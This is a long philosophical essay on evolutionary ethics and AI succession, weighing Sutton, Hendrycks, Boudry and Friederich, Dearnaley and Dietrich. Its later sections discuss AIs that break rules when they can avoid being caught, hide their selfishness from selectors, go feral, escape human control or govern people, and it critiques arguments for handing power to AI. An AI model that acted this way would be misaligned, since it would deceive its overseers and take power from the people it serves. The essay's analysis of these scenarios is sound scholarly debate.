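### Waddington and the function of moral beliefs

C. H. Waddington, a Cambridge embryologist, had defended a similar theory a year before the lecture, in *Science and Ethics* (1942). Broad chaired a meeting that May at which Waddington debated it with the philosopher A. C. Ewing. In his published comments, Broad (1942), in *The Relations Between Science and Ethics*, reduced the part of the theory that concerned evolution to four propositions:

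1. Over the course of history, people's social relations have changed mainly in one direction.
2. These changes have had one main cause.
3. That cause is people's moral beliefs, feelings and practices.
4. A moral belief is correct if it helps to carry society further in the same direction, or stops it from turning aside or going back.

The first three propositions are claims about history and psychology. Proposition 4 is the bridge premise, and Broad pointed out that it does not follow from the others. He added that no scientific method could test it and that it did not have "the slightest trace of self-evidence".

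Waddington had not made the mistake Moore complained of, because he agreed that nobody can define "good" without using another moral word. Broad suggested that he might hold a view about what *makes* things good, namely that they are good only because they keep social evolution going. This view is consistent, but Broad asked how Waddington could know it was true. To learn that everything with this feature is good, he would have to examine some examples and see that they were good, and in places he seemed to deny that anyone can do this.

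Waddington thought psychoanalysis filled the gap. A small boy hits his sister, finds that his parents are angry, and comes to feel guilty about hitting. As Broad understood the theory, the function of such feelings is to let people live together, just as the function of the lungs is to get air into the blood. In the species as a whole, their function is to keep society changing in its usual direction. A moral belief that fails to do this is "false" in the way that a lung that fails to get air into the blood is diseased.

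Doctors do judge lungs by a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's tastes, which makes the comparison appealing. Broad suspected that the word "function" already carried some moral meaning. Even if it doesn't, knowing what a part does is not enough to tell us whether we should want it done. The function of a tapeworm's hooks is to hold it to the gut wall. Strong hooks do this well, but the person carrying the worm would be better off if they failed. If rulers had spent most of history tightening their control over everyone else, a belief in freedom would be a malfunction by Waddington's standard.

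Broad also thought the standard was almost useless in practice. He imagined someone with a limited income who must choose between a pension for his old nurse and a better education for his gifted son. Broad doubted that the main direction of social change throughout human history could help him decide. Waddington replied that all moral standards are difficult to apply. Broad answered that the difficulty is a matter of degree, since a person who cared only about happiness would at least know what to look for.

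People trying to apply Waddington's standard to AI would have the same trouble. One person might say that societies have gradually extended moral concern to more kinds of being, and that AIs come next. Another might say that ordinary people have gradually gained more say in how they live, and that handing power to AIs would reverse this. Both descriptions are partly true.

### Choosing among trends

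After the Second World War, the philosopher H. J. Paton replied to both biologists in a chapter also called *Science and Ethics*. He thought people who look to nature for moral guidance already know what they approve of and pick out the parts of nature that match. A clergyman had once told him that we should face our difficulties as seagulls always face the wind and rain, and Paton wondered what to make of cattle, which turn their rumps to the wind and rain.

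Paton thought that Julian Huxley and Waddington were doing the same thing on a grander scale. Evolution on Earth has hundreds of trends, and Huxley had chosen one. Anyone who says that insects are a poor model because they have stopped evolving must already prefer change to stability, and that preference doesn't come from biology. Paton said that such writers "inject, or project, moral principles into evolution" and then believe they have found them there.

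Many species have died out, so Paton also asked why we should not follow that trend and aim for extinction. He obviously expected his readers to find this absurd. Some successionists would not, including the AI researcher at Faggella's second symposium who didn't mind if no humans survived. But even that researcher would presumably be sorry if an asteroid killed everyone next year, before AI could carry on without us, although that extinction would be natural too. He accepts human extinction only if something he values outlasts us, so he too is choosing among trends by a standard that doesn't come from the trends themselves.

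### Richards and the evolved concern for others

In "A Defense of Evolutionary Ethics" (1986), Robert J. Richards, a historian and philosopher of science at the University of Chicago, based his argument on what evolution has made of us rather than on where it is going. Several philosophers replied in the journal *Biology and Philosophy*, and Richards restated the argument and answered them in "Justification Through Biological Faith."

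Richards asked his readers to grant that natural selection, acting on families and groups, has made human beings care about the good of their community. On this assumption, people help others in distress, even when it leaves them somewhat worse off, and they approve of those who do the same. Richards claimed only that if the assumption is true, moral duties follow from it without any fallacy. He did not try to prove the assumption itself.

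In his first argument, Richards gets from facts to duties by a rule of inference instead of a premise. From "if it is raining, the street is wet" and "it is raining", people infer that the street is wet. They are using a rule that logicians call *modus ponens*, but they don't state it as a premise. Richards held that we have also evolved a practical rule, which takes us from "this would help the community" to "I ought to do it". A woman who sees a child drowning and concludes that she ought to try to save him is following that rule.

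That change makes less difference than it seems to, because anyone can turn a premise into a rule. A successionist could adopt a rule for inferring "I ought to do it" from "this would bring more intelligence into the universe". Richards therefore had to justify his own rule. He argued that logic is in the same position, since philosophers ultimately defend its rules by showing that they fit the judgements of rational people.

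The philosopher William Hughes objected that no rational person disputes the basic rules of logic, whereas people do dispute basic moral principles. Richards replied that if his account of evolution is true, moral people will accept the principle of altruism because they are made that way. He also cited a 1983 study of scientists with no training in logic. When shown the rules in schematic form, 11% failed to recognise *modus ponens* as valid, and almost 60% failed to recognise *modus tollens*, the rule behind "If it is raining, the street is wet. The street is not wet. So it is not raining."

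The study supports Richards's point that people can rely on a rule in daily life and fail to recognise it on paper. But we know those scientists were mistaken because we can check the rule. Each of the two sentences is either true or false, which gives four combinations, and *modus tollens* doesn't lead from true premises to a false conclusion in any of them. The result would be the same however our brains had evolved. Richards had no such check for the rule of altruism, only the fact that people approve of altruism.

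He had another argument for readers who doubted that rule. He said that because we have evolved to be altruistic, we ought to be altruistic. This step from fact to duty relies on a more general rule, that if something is *fundamentally* of a certain kind, it ought to act accordingly.

Thomas Henry Huxley's example of the thief and the philanthropist applies here too. Richards agreed that evolution has also given us selfish and warlike urges. The philosopher Alan Gewirth's main objection was that a process which accounts for both moral and immoral acts doesn't properly explain either. Richards answered that different evolutionary pressures produced our kindness and our aggression. That may be so, but their separate histories don't tell us which one is fundamental. A general might choose aggression. Richards chose altruism, as most of us would, but he seems to have chosen it because it is morally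 better.

Part of the difficulty is that Richards, in the original article, used "ought" in the same sense in morals as in science, where it describes what we expect, as in "after a flash of lightning, there ought to be thunder". In this sense a kind person ought to help a stranger, but a car thief who sees a laptop on the back seat also ought to break the window.

Two other critics were less successful. Laurence Thomas argued that altruism is reasonable only if you can count on others to be altruistic too, and that evolution doesn't guarantee this. Richards replied that Thomas had confused whether altruism benefits the altruist with whether it is right. Roger Trigg doubted that selection could produce concern for strangers who will never repay it, because it takes resources away from one's family. Richards thought that everyday kindness takes few resources, and noted that the miserly Scrooge,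 unlike the kind Bob Cratchit, left no descendants.

Even if Richards's argument worked, it would not settle what to do about AI, because he held that culture and reason determine who belongs to the community. He said that people on both sides of the abortion debate may be acting from altruism and disagree only about whether a fetus is a member, in which case neither side is immoral. By the same reasoning, a person who welcomes AIs as new members and a person who opposes them to protect the present members could both be acting well.

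Richards's example of an Inca priest shows that good motives don't settle whether an act is right. The priest sacrifices a virgin every year because he believes it helps his people, and Richards considered him a good man because of that motive. Richards added that people later realized such sacrifices did not help the community. This addresses the priest's factual mistake, but the girl would have had grounds for complaint even if the sacrifices had worked. People deciding whether to hand the world to AI need to know whether they should do it, as well as whether their motives are good.

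### Explaining morality without justifying it

Ruse thought Richards was attempting something impossible. In articles from 1985 and 1986, he and the biologist Edward O. Wilson argued that evolution explains why we have moral beliefs and that nothing justifies them. *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics* (Ruse 2009) opens with their claim that ethics is "an illusion put in place by natural selection to make us good cooperators". On this view, people really do have moral feelings, and the illusion is the belief that these feelings reflect duties that exist regardless of what anyone feels. The illusion is useful because someone who believes that cheating is truly wrong will probably cheat less than someone who thinks he merely dislikes it.

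The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* distinguishes three uses of evolution: explaining moral behaviour, deriving duties, and deciding whether there are any moral truths. Ruse and Wilson offered an explanation of moral behaviour and drew a conclusion about moral truth, but they gave up on deriving duties. They therefore needed no premise linking facts to duties, though they did need one about evidence, roughly that if we would have had the same moral beliefs whether or not they were true, having them gives us no reason to think they are true.

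Darwin had already imagined a case that supports this. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he wrote that if people had grown up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, as worker bees do. They would presumably feel as sure of this as we do that such killing is wrong.

Our moral beliefs come from reasoning as well as selection, however, and people sometimes reason their way to conclusions that would have done little to help their ancestors leave descendants. One example, which Peter Singer used against de Waal, is the idea that a stranger's pain matters as much as a friend's. Ruse and Wilson could reply that this reasoning starts from sympathy, which selection produced. But a belief that began in an unreliable feeling may still hold up under criticism, and their argument gives us no reason to ignore that criticism.

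If Ruse and Wilson are nevertheless right, nobody has a justified duty to protect humanity from AI successors, to welcome those successors, or to bring more consciousness into the universe.

If an evolutionary origin discredits loyalty to humanity, it also discredits the feelings that successionists appeal to. A successionist may say that people cling to humanity because their genes make them favour their own kind, and this is probably partly true. But Sutton asks us to greet AI with pride and to think of AIs as our offspring, and hardly any feeling has a plainer evolutionary explanation than pride in one's offspring. Admiration for intelligence probably has one too, since clever allies were useful.

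Most people would still want to go on living and want their children to live after them, and they could act on those wishes without calling them duties. A successionist could act on different wishes but couldn't tell the others they were doing wrong.

### An evolutionary argument against AI standing

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI safety on the forum LessWrong, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Sutton's in *2.5. Evolution and Ethics* (2024). He calls evolution the source of ethics and argues that evolved beings with minds like ours have a very different moral status from well-designed artificial beings, even equally capable ones.

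Dearnaley argues that goals must have appeared somewhere between chemistry, which has none, and psychology, which is full of them. He thinks they appeared with evolution. Natural selection favoured organisms that behaved as if they wanted to survive and reproduce. Among social animals, it also favoured a sense of fairness and hostility towards rule-breakers. Every evolved creature is therefore self-interested, at least on behalf of its genes. He says that if such a creature can also think as we do, we should probably treat it as a *moral patient*, a being whose interests count morally, as long as we practically can.

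Dearnaley argues that a constructed being gets its goals from its makers. Competent makers would build an AI to want what they want, and it would care about its own welfare only as far as that helped it serve them. Dearnaley concludes that such an AI would not want to be a moral patient and that we should not treat it as one.

Dearnaley says that he has lost the ordinary sense of "ought", in which a duty has authority over us, and that he is not interested in discussing it. He keeps the engineer's sense, as in "we ought to use this beam for the bridge", which means that otherwise the bridge may fall down. Paton had accepted an "ought" of this kind, because people can use science to learn how to get what they have already decided they want. But this "ought" does not apply to someone who wants something else. On this account, a successionist who wants AIs to have purposes of their own has no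 reason to build obedient ones.

The conclusion about moral status also needs a bridge premise, something like "we need not give moral standing to a being that doesn't want it". A newborn baby doesn't want moral standing, since it has no idea what that is, but its pain matters. If an obedient AI could suffer, its suffering might matter too, even if it never complained. Dearnaley could answer that a good designer would not build an AI that suffers. That would be an excellent policy, but the argument would then depend on the AI not suffering, rather than on it not wanting moral standing.

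It is also unclear whether evolution matters here in its own right. Dearnaley accepts that people could build AIs with any goals, including selfish ones. A selfish AI would want things for itself much as an evolved animal does, so it would have a claim to moral standing if wanting things for oneself is what gives a being that standing. Natural selection produced the ancestors of dogs, and people then bred dogs to be useful and friendly, but hardly anyone thinks this makes a sheepdog's pain matter less than a wolf's.

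Dearnaley also says that a constructed agent's purpose is to maximise its creators' evolutionary fitness. This doesn't fit well with his claim that its goals should copy theirs, since people want many things besides descendants. Few men regularly donate sperm, for example, though doing so would increase their fitness. An AI that tried to maximise their fitness would interfere with what they want.

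Sutton and Dearnaley make the same distinction in the history of life, between things that evolved and things that someone designed. Sutton thinks we should be proud that designed things are taking over, while Dearnaley thinks that well-designed things should serve the creatures that made them. The same facts can't entail both that we ought to hand over power and that we ought not to, because they would then contradict one another. Both men rely on something besides the distinction, since Sutton values the understanding of intelligence and Dearnaley takes human goals as his starting point.

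Paton noticed a similar clash in his own time. Julian Huxley found liberal principles in nature, while Stalin found a struggle of opposites that moved "onward and upward" towards communism. Paton thought this was enough to suggest that the whole method rested on an illusion. That inference is a little hasty, because two doctors can read the same X-ray differently and one of them can be right. But the doctors can order another scan and they agree on what would count as a broken bone, whereas Huxley and Stalin could have agreed on all the fossil evidence without getting any closer on politics.

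The disagreement over AI is partly factual, however. Dearnaley says that Darwinian evolution does not operate on constructed agents. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* predicts that it will, through competition among companies and armed forces. If that happens, even AIs that began as obedient tools might develop something like self-interest. On Dearnaley's reasoning, they would then have a better claim to moral standing, although their makers would have less reason to trust them.

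## Whether AI succession is natural or inevitable

Someone who agrees that evolution creates no duties may still think that AI will take over no matter what anyone does, or that its rise is natural, as the rise of the mammals was. These are factual claims, so pointing to the gap between "is" and "ought" doesn't answer them. Richard Sutton has given an unusually explicit argument that succession is inevitable.

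### Sutton's four steps

In his 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton argued in four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a shared view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to reach superintelligence, which exceeds it.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

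He concluded that power will pass to AI or to people whom AI has augmented. Patel accepted every step.

Step 1 describes the present accurately, but governments that disagree about how to run the world can still agree on a single issue. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to cut the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich point out that states have offered other states help with nuclear power in return for not building nuclear weapons. They add that AI might be harder to regulate, because nuclear regulators can concentrate on a few critical steps, such as enriching uranium, whereas AI could cause a catastrophe in many ways.

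In 2026, scientists were still asking for controls of this kind on AI. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary publicised three researchers' recommendation that the copying of AI systems stay under centralised human control, and their hope that regulations would come in time. That July, Rana and Singh (2026) pointed out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators would first need a measurable way to decide which systems to control. The ozone treaty could list the chemicals it covered, and an AI treaty would need something equally definite. Sutton is therefore right that nobody can now impose a decision about AI on the whole world, but his conclusion holds only if this remains true until superintelligence arrives.

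Step 2 may not be necessary, because developers already train systems whose inner workings they only partly understand, and they could reach superintelligence the same way. Step 3 is plausible, since nothing about human-level intelligence makes it a natural stopping point. A chess program beat the world champion in 1997, and chess programs kept improving. But step 3 also assumes that people won't agree to stop.

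Step 4 has an impressive precedent in human power over other animals. People are weaker than tigers and gorillas, yet both species now survive only if people let them. Boudry and Friederich report that humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the weight of all mammals on Earth. Among humans, however, the cleverest people seldom rule. Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess computers now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control than they used to be.

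But a general-purpose AI agent, unlike a chess program, might have aims in the wider world. Many writers on AI risk argue that an agent with almost any goal has reason to protect itself and gather resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums this up as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Boudry finds the argument weak, and thinks a desire to dominate must come either from programmers or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

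Power can also shift to AIs without anyone wanting it to. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks imagines a company whose AI has written good advertisements for a year. The managers stop checking its work because checking costs money. Later they let it plan whole campaigns, use the bank accounts, and hire and fire staff. A rival that keeps people in charge of these tasks falls behind. Step 4 could therefore come true through a long series of sensible business decisions, which seems a better reason to believe it than the fate of the gorillas.

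Succession is a serious possibility if developers keep competing without an agreement, but "inevitable" is too strong. Sutton's conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because it would be true even if power passed only to augmented humans, which would leave humanity in charge in some form.

### What follows if nobody can stop it

If Sutton is right that AI succession is inevitable, nobody has a duty to prevent it. But that doesn't oblige anyone to welcome it, just as nobody is obliged to welcome an earthquake. Nor does it follow that anyone should hasten it. Most people will outlive their parents and can't change that, but they don't conclude that they should make their parents die sooner.

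Sutton's argument also implies no date for AI succession. It would be equally correct if AI took over in 2030 or in 2900, and about 35 generations of people could live in between. Anyone who says we must build superintelligence *now* needs a separate reason for the hurry.

One possible reason to hurry is that every year without superintelligence is a year in which it isn't spreading to the stars. Hendrycks replied that even so, slowing down would lose at most a few colonised galaxies a year, which is negligible beside the risk of ruining the whole future by rushing. If, to use invented numbers, AI could eventually settle a billion galaxies and each year of delay lost five of them, a century of delay would lose 500, or one in two million. The delay would be justified if it cut the chance of losing everything by more than one in two million. This assumes that all galaxies are equally valuable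 and that waiting brings no dangers of its own. It also leaves out people alive today, some of whom might die of diseases that a superintelligence could have cured.

Even if succession is inevitable, that doesn't settle what form it will take, either. Sutton accepted that his four steps allow for both good and bad outcomes. Patel compared the situation to bringing up children. He said parents shouldn't plan for a son to become president, but should teach him to be honest and to refuse to do harm in case he becomes one. Sutton asked whether there are any values we can all agree on, and said it was "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future evolve the way one wants.

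That is a fair warning to anyone planning the next thousand years. But the people who build an AI can't avoid influencing what it will do, even if they give the matter no thought. Parents who refuse to teach a child any values because people disagree about them have still made a choice about the child's upbringing. Sutton also remarked that most people have no say over who controls the atom bombs and little say over their own governments. This is true, but it is a poor reason for them to give up the say they do have.

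Huxley expected the cosmic process to win in the end, as the Earth declined, but he still thought the struggle against it worthwhile because of the lives people could lead in the meantime. He closed his Oxford lecture with lines from Tennyson's "Ulysses", in which an old king sets out on a last voyage, knowing that he may drown but hoping to do some noble work first.

Huxley's example of the cooling Earth supports resistance more than it seems to, because nobody makes the Earth cool, but AI can take over only if people build it. Each developer may truthfully say, "If I don't build it, someone else will," but that doesn't mean that all of them together have no choice. Similarly, every spectator at a football match may have to stand because the people in front are standing, although they could all see equally well sitting down.

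### Whether AI is part of the garden

Huxley told people to combat the struggle for existence, but it isn't obvious that AI has anything to do with that struggle. Because people make AI, it belongs by Huxley's definition to the state of art, along with cathedrals and gardens, so his lecture gives no direct reason to oppose it. A successionist could even claim him as an ally and describe AI as the finest thing people have ever made.

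Not everything in Huxley's "state of art" is good. When he wrote about the Forth Bridge in the Prolegomena, he also mentioned an ironclad, an armoured warship, lying offshore. Human skill produced both, and whether to welcome either depends on what it is for. A successionist who calls AI a work of art also gives up most of the appeal to nature, because AI is then natural only in the broad sense that ironclads are.

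Sutton calls our time the "age of design" because he expects us to understand the intelligence we build. Today's AI hardly fits this description. Boudry and Friederich compare its makers to breeders who worked by trial and error before anyone knew about genes, and who sometimes produced a poisonous new variety of potato. By this comparison, an AI system is less like the Forth Bridge than like Huxley's prize pansy, which gardeners produced by selection without knowing how it worked. The pansy still belonged to the garden, because gardeners decided which plants to keep.

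Huxley added, however, that if his colonists failed because they quarrelled among themselves, some of their English animals and plants would "pass into the feral state" and become part of the wilderness. Competition between AI developers might similarly let AI systems escape human control.

### Natural selection among AIs

Hendrycks argues that AI development meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes or sex. The first is *variation*, and many different AIs exist. The second is *retention*, meaning that later versions resemble earlier ones, which happens whenever developers copy, adapt or imitate an existing system. The third is *differential fitness*, meaning that some versions spread more than others.

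Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish AIs, meaning AIs that behave in ways that spread their own kind at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. An AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "never break the law", so it will sometimes do better. An AI that has become part of a company's daily operations is harder to switch off than one that hasn't, so it is more likely to remain in use.

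Lewontin's conditions guarantee that selection takes place, but they don't determine which traits it favours. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites, helps here. In its simplest form, where copies are exactly like their originals, it says

change in the average of *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average of *w*

where *z* is how much of a trait each AI has and *w* is the number of copies it leaves. Suppose that five AIs always obey the law (*z* = 0) and five break it when they can get away with it (*z* = 1). If the law-abiding ones leave 1 copy each and the others leave 1.2, the lawbreakers' share rises from 50% to about 54.5% in one round. If customers find out and the lawbreakers leave only 0.8 copies each, their share falls to about 44.4%. The conditions for natural selection hold in both cases. Everything depends on what the people doing the choosing notice and care about.

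Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI development to domestication. By the usual definition, an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction. Wolves evolved traits that helped them survive and reproduce, but people bred many dogs to be meek and obedient and killed dogs that bit them. This selection was severe, and it produced the opposite of selfishness. Developers likewise decide which AI systems to release, change or abandon, and they have strong reason to abandon any that customers find deceitful or domineering.

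Boudry and Friederich add that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, because passengers avoid airlines that crash. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures at the company and contributed to its bankruptcy.

Hendrycks had anticipated the comparison with breeding in an appendix to his paper. He argued that people who are nominally in control often select whatever keeps them competitive, which may differ greatly from what they would freely choose. A manager who would like a more cautious AI may still buy the faster one because a rival has bought it. Hendrycks concluded that the distinction between artificial and natural selection isn't useful here.

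Both sides are partly right. Breeders under pressure still choose which animals to keep, and they can reject a dog that bites them. But they can select only on traits they can see, and they reject bad traits only to the extent that they suffer from them. Aviation is a favorable example because crashes are public and kill the airline's own customers. An AI that helps its owner by secretly cheating strangers may please its owner, who would then have little reason to reject it.

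Boudry and Friederich admit much of this. They point out that people have bred vicious dogs on purpose and that an army could breed lethal AIs, so "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". They also agree with Hendrycks that AIs could gravely endanger human societies if they went feral, copying themselves and competing for computing power with nobody in charge. They deny only that the market for AI already works this way.

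One objection is that an AI might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. One reply is that the AI would have to be selfish already to want to hide it. This is a good reply to the claim that selection creates selfishness from nothing. It is less reassuring if a flaw in training could produce the first selfish AI, because selection might then keep the versions that hid their selfishness best.

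### The debate in 2026

In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels raise new objections. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standards and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. According to Boudry, who quotes them at length, they think current research is moving towards ecosystem scenarios.

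Their most interesting objection is that farmers select animals for things like fur and milk, whereas developers select AIs for intelligence, the advantage that lets people stay in control. Boudry answers with the example of chess computers. Breeders have also made sheepdogs cleverer without losing control of them, but no sheepdog has come close to outwitting the shepherd.

Müller and his colleagues also object that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can copy and modify an AI once its developers publish it, and hobbyists, companies and criminals all want different things from it. Boudry replies that medieval dogs had thousands of breeders too, and that their different aims made the dogs more varied instead of making them all dominant. This seems right about the general trend, but one criminal with one very capable AI could still do harm.

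If AIs did go feral, trying to get rid of them might make matters worse, because any method that missed a few would leave the ones best at evading it, just as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this and thinks it plausible that some AIs will eventually go feral. But he expects something like the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has never produced a real catastrophe. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of full certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Following this principle doesn't require settling which side has the better forecast.

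*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes Boudry and Friederich's side, arguing that developers select AI for usefulness and so make it submissive, even sycophantic. Hendrycks also predicted sycophancy, but he counted it among the harmful traits that selection might favour, because an AI can spread by telling people what they want to hear. Whether sycophancy is seen as obedience or manipulation, it could mislead a user who wants the truth about a bad business plan.

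Most of this debate has relied on analogies, but there is now a small experiment. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, set up populations of 20 AI agents that answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. All the agents used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions each received. An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. The researchers replaced bankrupt agents with new ones, whose prompts were altered copies of those of the most profitable survivors.

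In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other, mistakes carried no penalty, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they produced. The average agent first used 309 tokens a question, so it lost about 209 units a round and would have been bankrupt by the fifth. After 25 rounds, token use had fallen to 160 a question, and accuracy had fallen from 37% to 10%. Accuracy fell even though nobody had rewarded wrong answers, because agents that wrote less worked less out. The correlation between an agent's accuracy and its token use was 0.82.

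The agents didn't know the rules, got no feedback and had no memory, so they can't have been scheming. In a control group with random removals and no market, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, though that change wasn't statistically significant. The fall to 10% therefore came from selection, not from how the researchers altered the prompts.

This experiment is a problem for the more comforting version of the domestication argument. The researchers controlled every removal and every copy, so these agents were as domesticated as any sheep, and they still developed a fault nobody had asked for. Pug breeders similarly wanted flat faces and also got dogs that struggle to breathe. But the agents' fault was bad arithmetic, not a desire for power, and real customers would probably abandon a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten. The experiment supports Hendrycks's claim that competition can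 make AIs worse without anyone intending it, but it doesn't test his claim that they will become selfish.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model to explore when selection might favour AIs that benefit people. In the model, an AI that helps people reproduces less in the short term but can strengthen people's ability to support AI systems. Selection can then favour a mixture of helpful and self-directed behaviour, because the mixture grows faster in the long run than either behaviour alone.

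An invented example shows how this is possible. Suppose that good and bad years alternate, and that self-directed AIs triple in a good year but shrink to a fifth in a bad one, when power stations fail and they need people to repair them. Over two years their numbers are multiplied by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The number of helpful AIs stays the same every year. A lineage that divides itself equally between the two types at the start of each year doubles in a good year and falls to 0.6 of its size in a bad one, so over two years it is multiplied by 1.2 and outgrows both. However, half of its members are still self-directed, and under some conditions in the model, selection favours no helpfulness at all.

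All of this weakens the argument that AI succession is good because it is natural. If Boudry and Friederich are right, people are still choosing which AIs to keep, so they, not evolution, are responsible for what happens. If Hendrycks is right, AI succession would be natural in a fairly strict sense, but because the struggle for existence had returned to the garden, which is what Huxley wanted people to resist.

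A third possibility is that AIs will direct their own development. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that people will at first decide which AI systems get computing power, and therefore which ones have successors. Boudry and Friederich doubt that a superintelligence would later tolerate a process as clumsy as blind selection when it could design its successors itself. In Huxley's garden analogy, it would then be the gardener rather than a plant or a weed.

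### A superintelligent administrator

Some people now expect to build something like the superhuman administrator of Huxley's colony. Huxley's two objections to letting anyone breed and cull humans apply differently when the administrator is an AI.

Huxley's first objection, that nobody is clever enough to choose, is much weaker against a superintelligent AI that governs the world. Such an AI might choose much better than any human judge. It still couldn't know some of what it needed in advance, since a child's future depends partly on accidents, such as whom she marries or whether a war breaks out. But it could arrange many of those circumstances, as a gardener arranges the soil and the light.

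Choosing the best citizens would remain a problem even for a cleverer administrator, because it requires a standard as well as skill. Huxley's administrator selects people according to his own ideal of a successful colony. A cleverer one would achieve that ideal more completely, which would make things worse if the ideal was bad. Huxley also remarked in the Prolegomena that "saviours of society" usually sell what intelligence they have to whoever controls physical force. An AI depends on computers and electricity, and the people who own these might supply its ideal.

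Huxley's second objection was that people who got used to removing the weak would lose the sympathy that holds society together. This objection still applies if an AI does the removing, because people would see their neighbours disappear even if they took no part. Either they would protest, and the AI would have to suppress them, or they would learn not to mind, and so lose the sympathy that Huxley wanted to protect.

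An AI might avoid making people callous by working gently and out of sight. It could arrange, for instance, that certain people never met anyone they wanted to have children with, without anybody knowing. Or it might keep order with machines, so that society no longer needed sympathy to hold it together. Huxley's objection fails in both cases, where we would still want it to hold, because he valued sympathy here for keeping society going. To object to such an AI, one has to say that it wrongs the people it manages, or that a life without sympathy is worse even in a stable society. Either claim would need support from something other than his argument about social bonds, such as his duty to make life better.

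An AI's makers may have trained it to be kind, but it has not had the childhood in which, on Huxley's account, people acquire a conscience. Even if it is intelligent enough to govern, it may not have one.

### Who would be the weeds?

In Huxley's garden analogy, people are currently the gardeners and AIs are the plants. If some AIs escaped and multiplied, they would be the weeds. Boudry suggests that people might then use tame AIs to hunt the escaped ones.

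If an AI governed instead, people might be in the position of the plants. In an 1863 article that Boudry and Friederich quote, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". Well-kept horses and dogs have pleasant lives in many ways. But in Huxley's perfect colony, every plant and animal has become so well adapted to human wants that it would die without human care. People who had depended on an AI for several generations might be just as helpless if it stopped looking after them.

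Humans might be the ones removed in Huxley's colony analogy. The administrator begins by clearing the island of its native people to make room for the newly arrived colonists, and if AIs are the new arrivals, we are the natives. Readers tend to identify with the colonists because Huxley wrote the story that way, but this doesn't assure them that the administrator would take their side. He protects the colonists only because he has been put in charge of their colony. Before anyone hands power to an AI, it would therefore be sensible to ask whose interests it is supposed to serve.

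Whoever it looked after, a ruling AI would have to keep defending its garden, partly by weeding out some of its own kind. Rapid multiplication threatened even Huxley's perfect colony, and software can multiply much faster than colonists. Four doublings might take the colonists a century, but a program whose copies doubled every hour would need four hours. Sutton described a related problem to Patel. An AI might send out copies of itself to learn things and then absorb what they had learned, but "you can lose your mind this way", because some of that material could contain viruses or hidden goals.

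Huxley wanted a gardener of human beings to do much less. In the last part of the Prolegomena, he says that when people garden themselves, they practically never select anyone. They do only the other half of the gardener's work, improving conditions so that citizens can develop their abilities freely. An AI could help with that half by designing better drains, medicines and crops, without deciding who should be born. People could give it this job without making it the administrator. The arrangement would be safe only as long as they could dismiss the AI, and nobody in Huxley's colony could dismiss the administrator.

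## Arguments for AI succession that do not appeal to evolution

A successionist can accept the objections to the evolutionary argument drawn from Huxley, Moore and Hume and still argue that AIs would be morally better than people, or would have better lives. Both arguments start from a moral premise, so the is-ought gap is not an objection to them.

### Dietrich's better robots

Huxley thought evolution had left people with ape and tiger impulses that they had a duty to resist. The philosopher Eric Dietrich, in *Homo sapiens 2.0*, starts from nearly the same beliefs and concludes that humanity should die out. His argument goes roughly like this:

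1. We have a duty to become more moral, so that we harm fewer living things.
2. Evolution gave us cruel tendencies that limit how moral we can become.
3. We can build machines that have our intelligence and sympathy without those tendencies.
4. So we ought to build them and then bring about our own extinction.

Dietrich describes moral growth as a "Copernican turn". A child who pulls the wings off flies learns that other creatures feel pain as he does. He concludes that they matter too, since he matters and they are like him, and he stops treating himself as the centre of the universe. Dietrich thinks that our species hasn't finished this turn in 200,000 years and that machines with sympathy would finish it at once.

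To support premise 2, Dietrich traces child abuse, racism and rape to preferences for kin, group and mating that helped our ancestors reproduce. He reports, for example, that having a stepfather is the best predictor of whether a child will be abused. But most stepfathers never harm a child, and people can control a tendency they have inherited. Dietrich's own example of slavery counts against him. He says that whole societies thought it decent 150 years ago and that every country has now outlawed it, although many people still practise it. Evolution can't have changed human nature much in 150 years, so people then could have behaved much better than they did, and the same may be true of us.

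Premise 3 depends on Dietrich's claim that "consciousness is got for free". He reasons that we are machines with human-level intelligence and we are conscious, so a machine with human-level intelligence would almost certainly be conscious too. The same reasoning would show that trout are warm-blooded, because whales swim and are warm-blooded. He then says that the Copernican turn will produce sympathy in the machines, but he earlier made sympathy part of that turn, so the builders would have to supply at least some of the sympathy.

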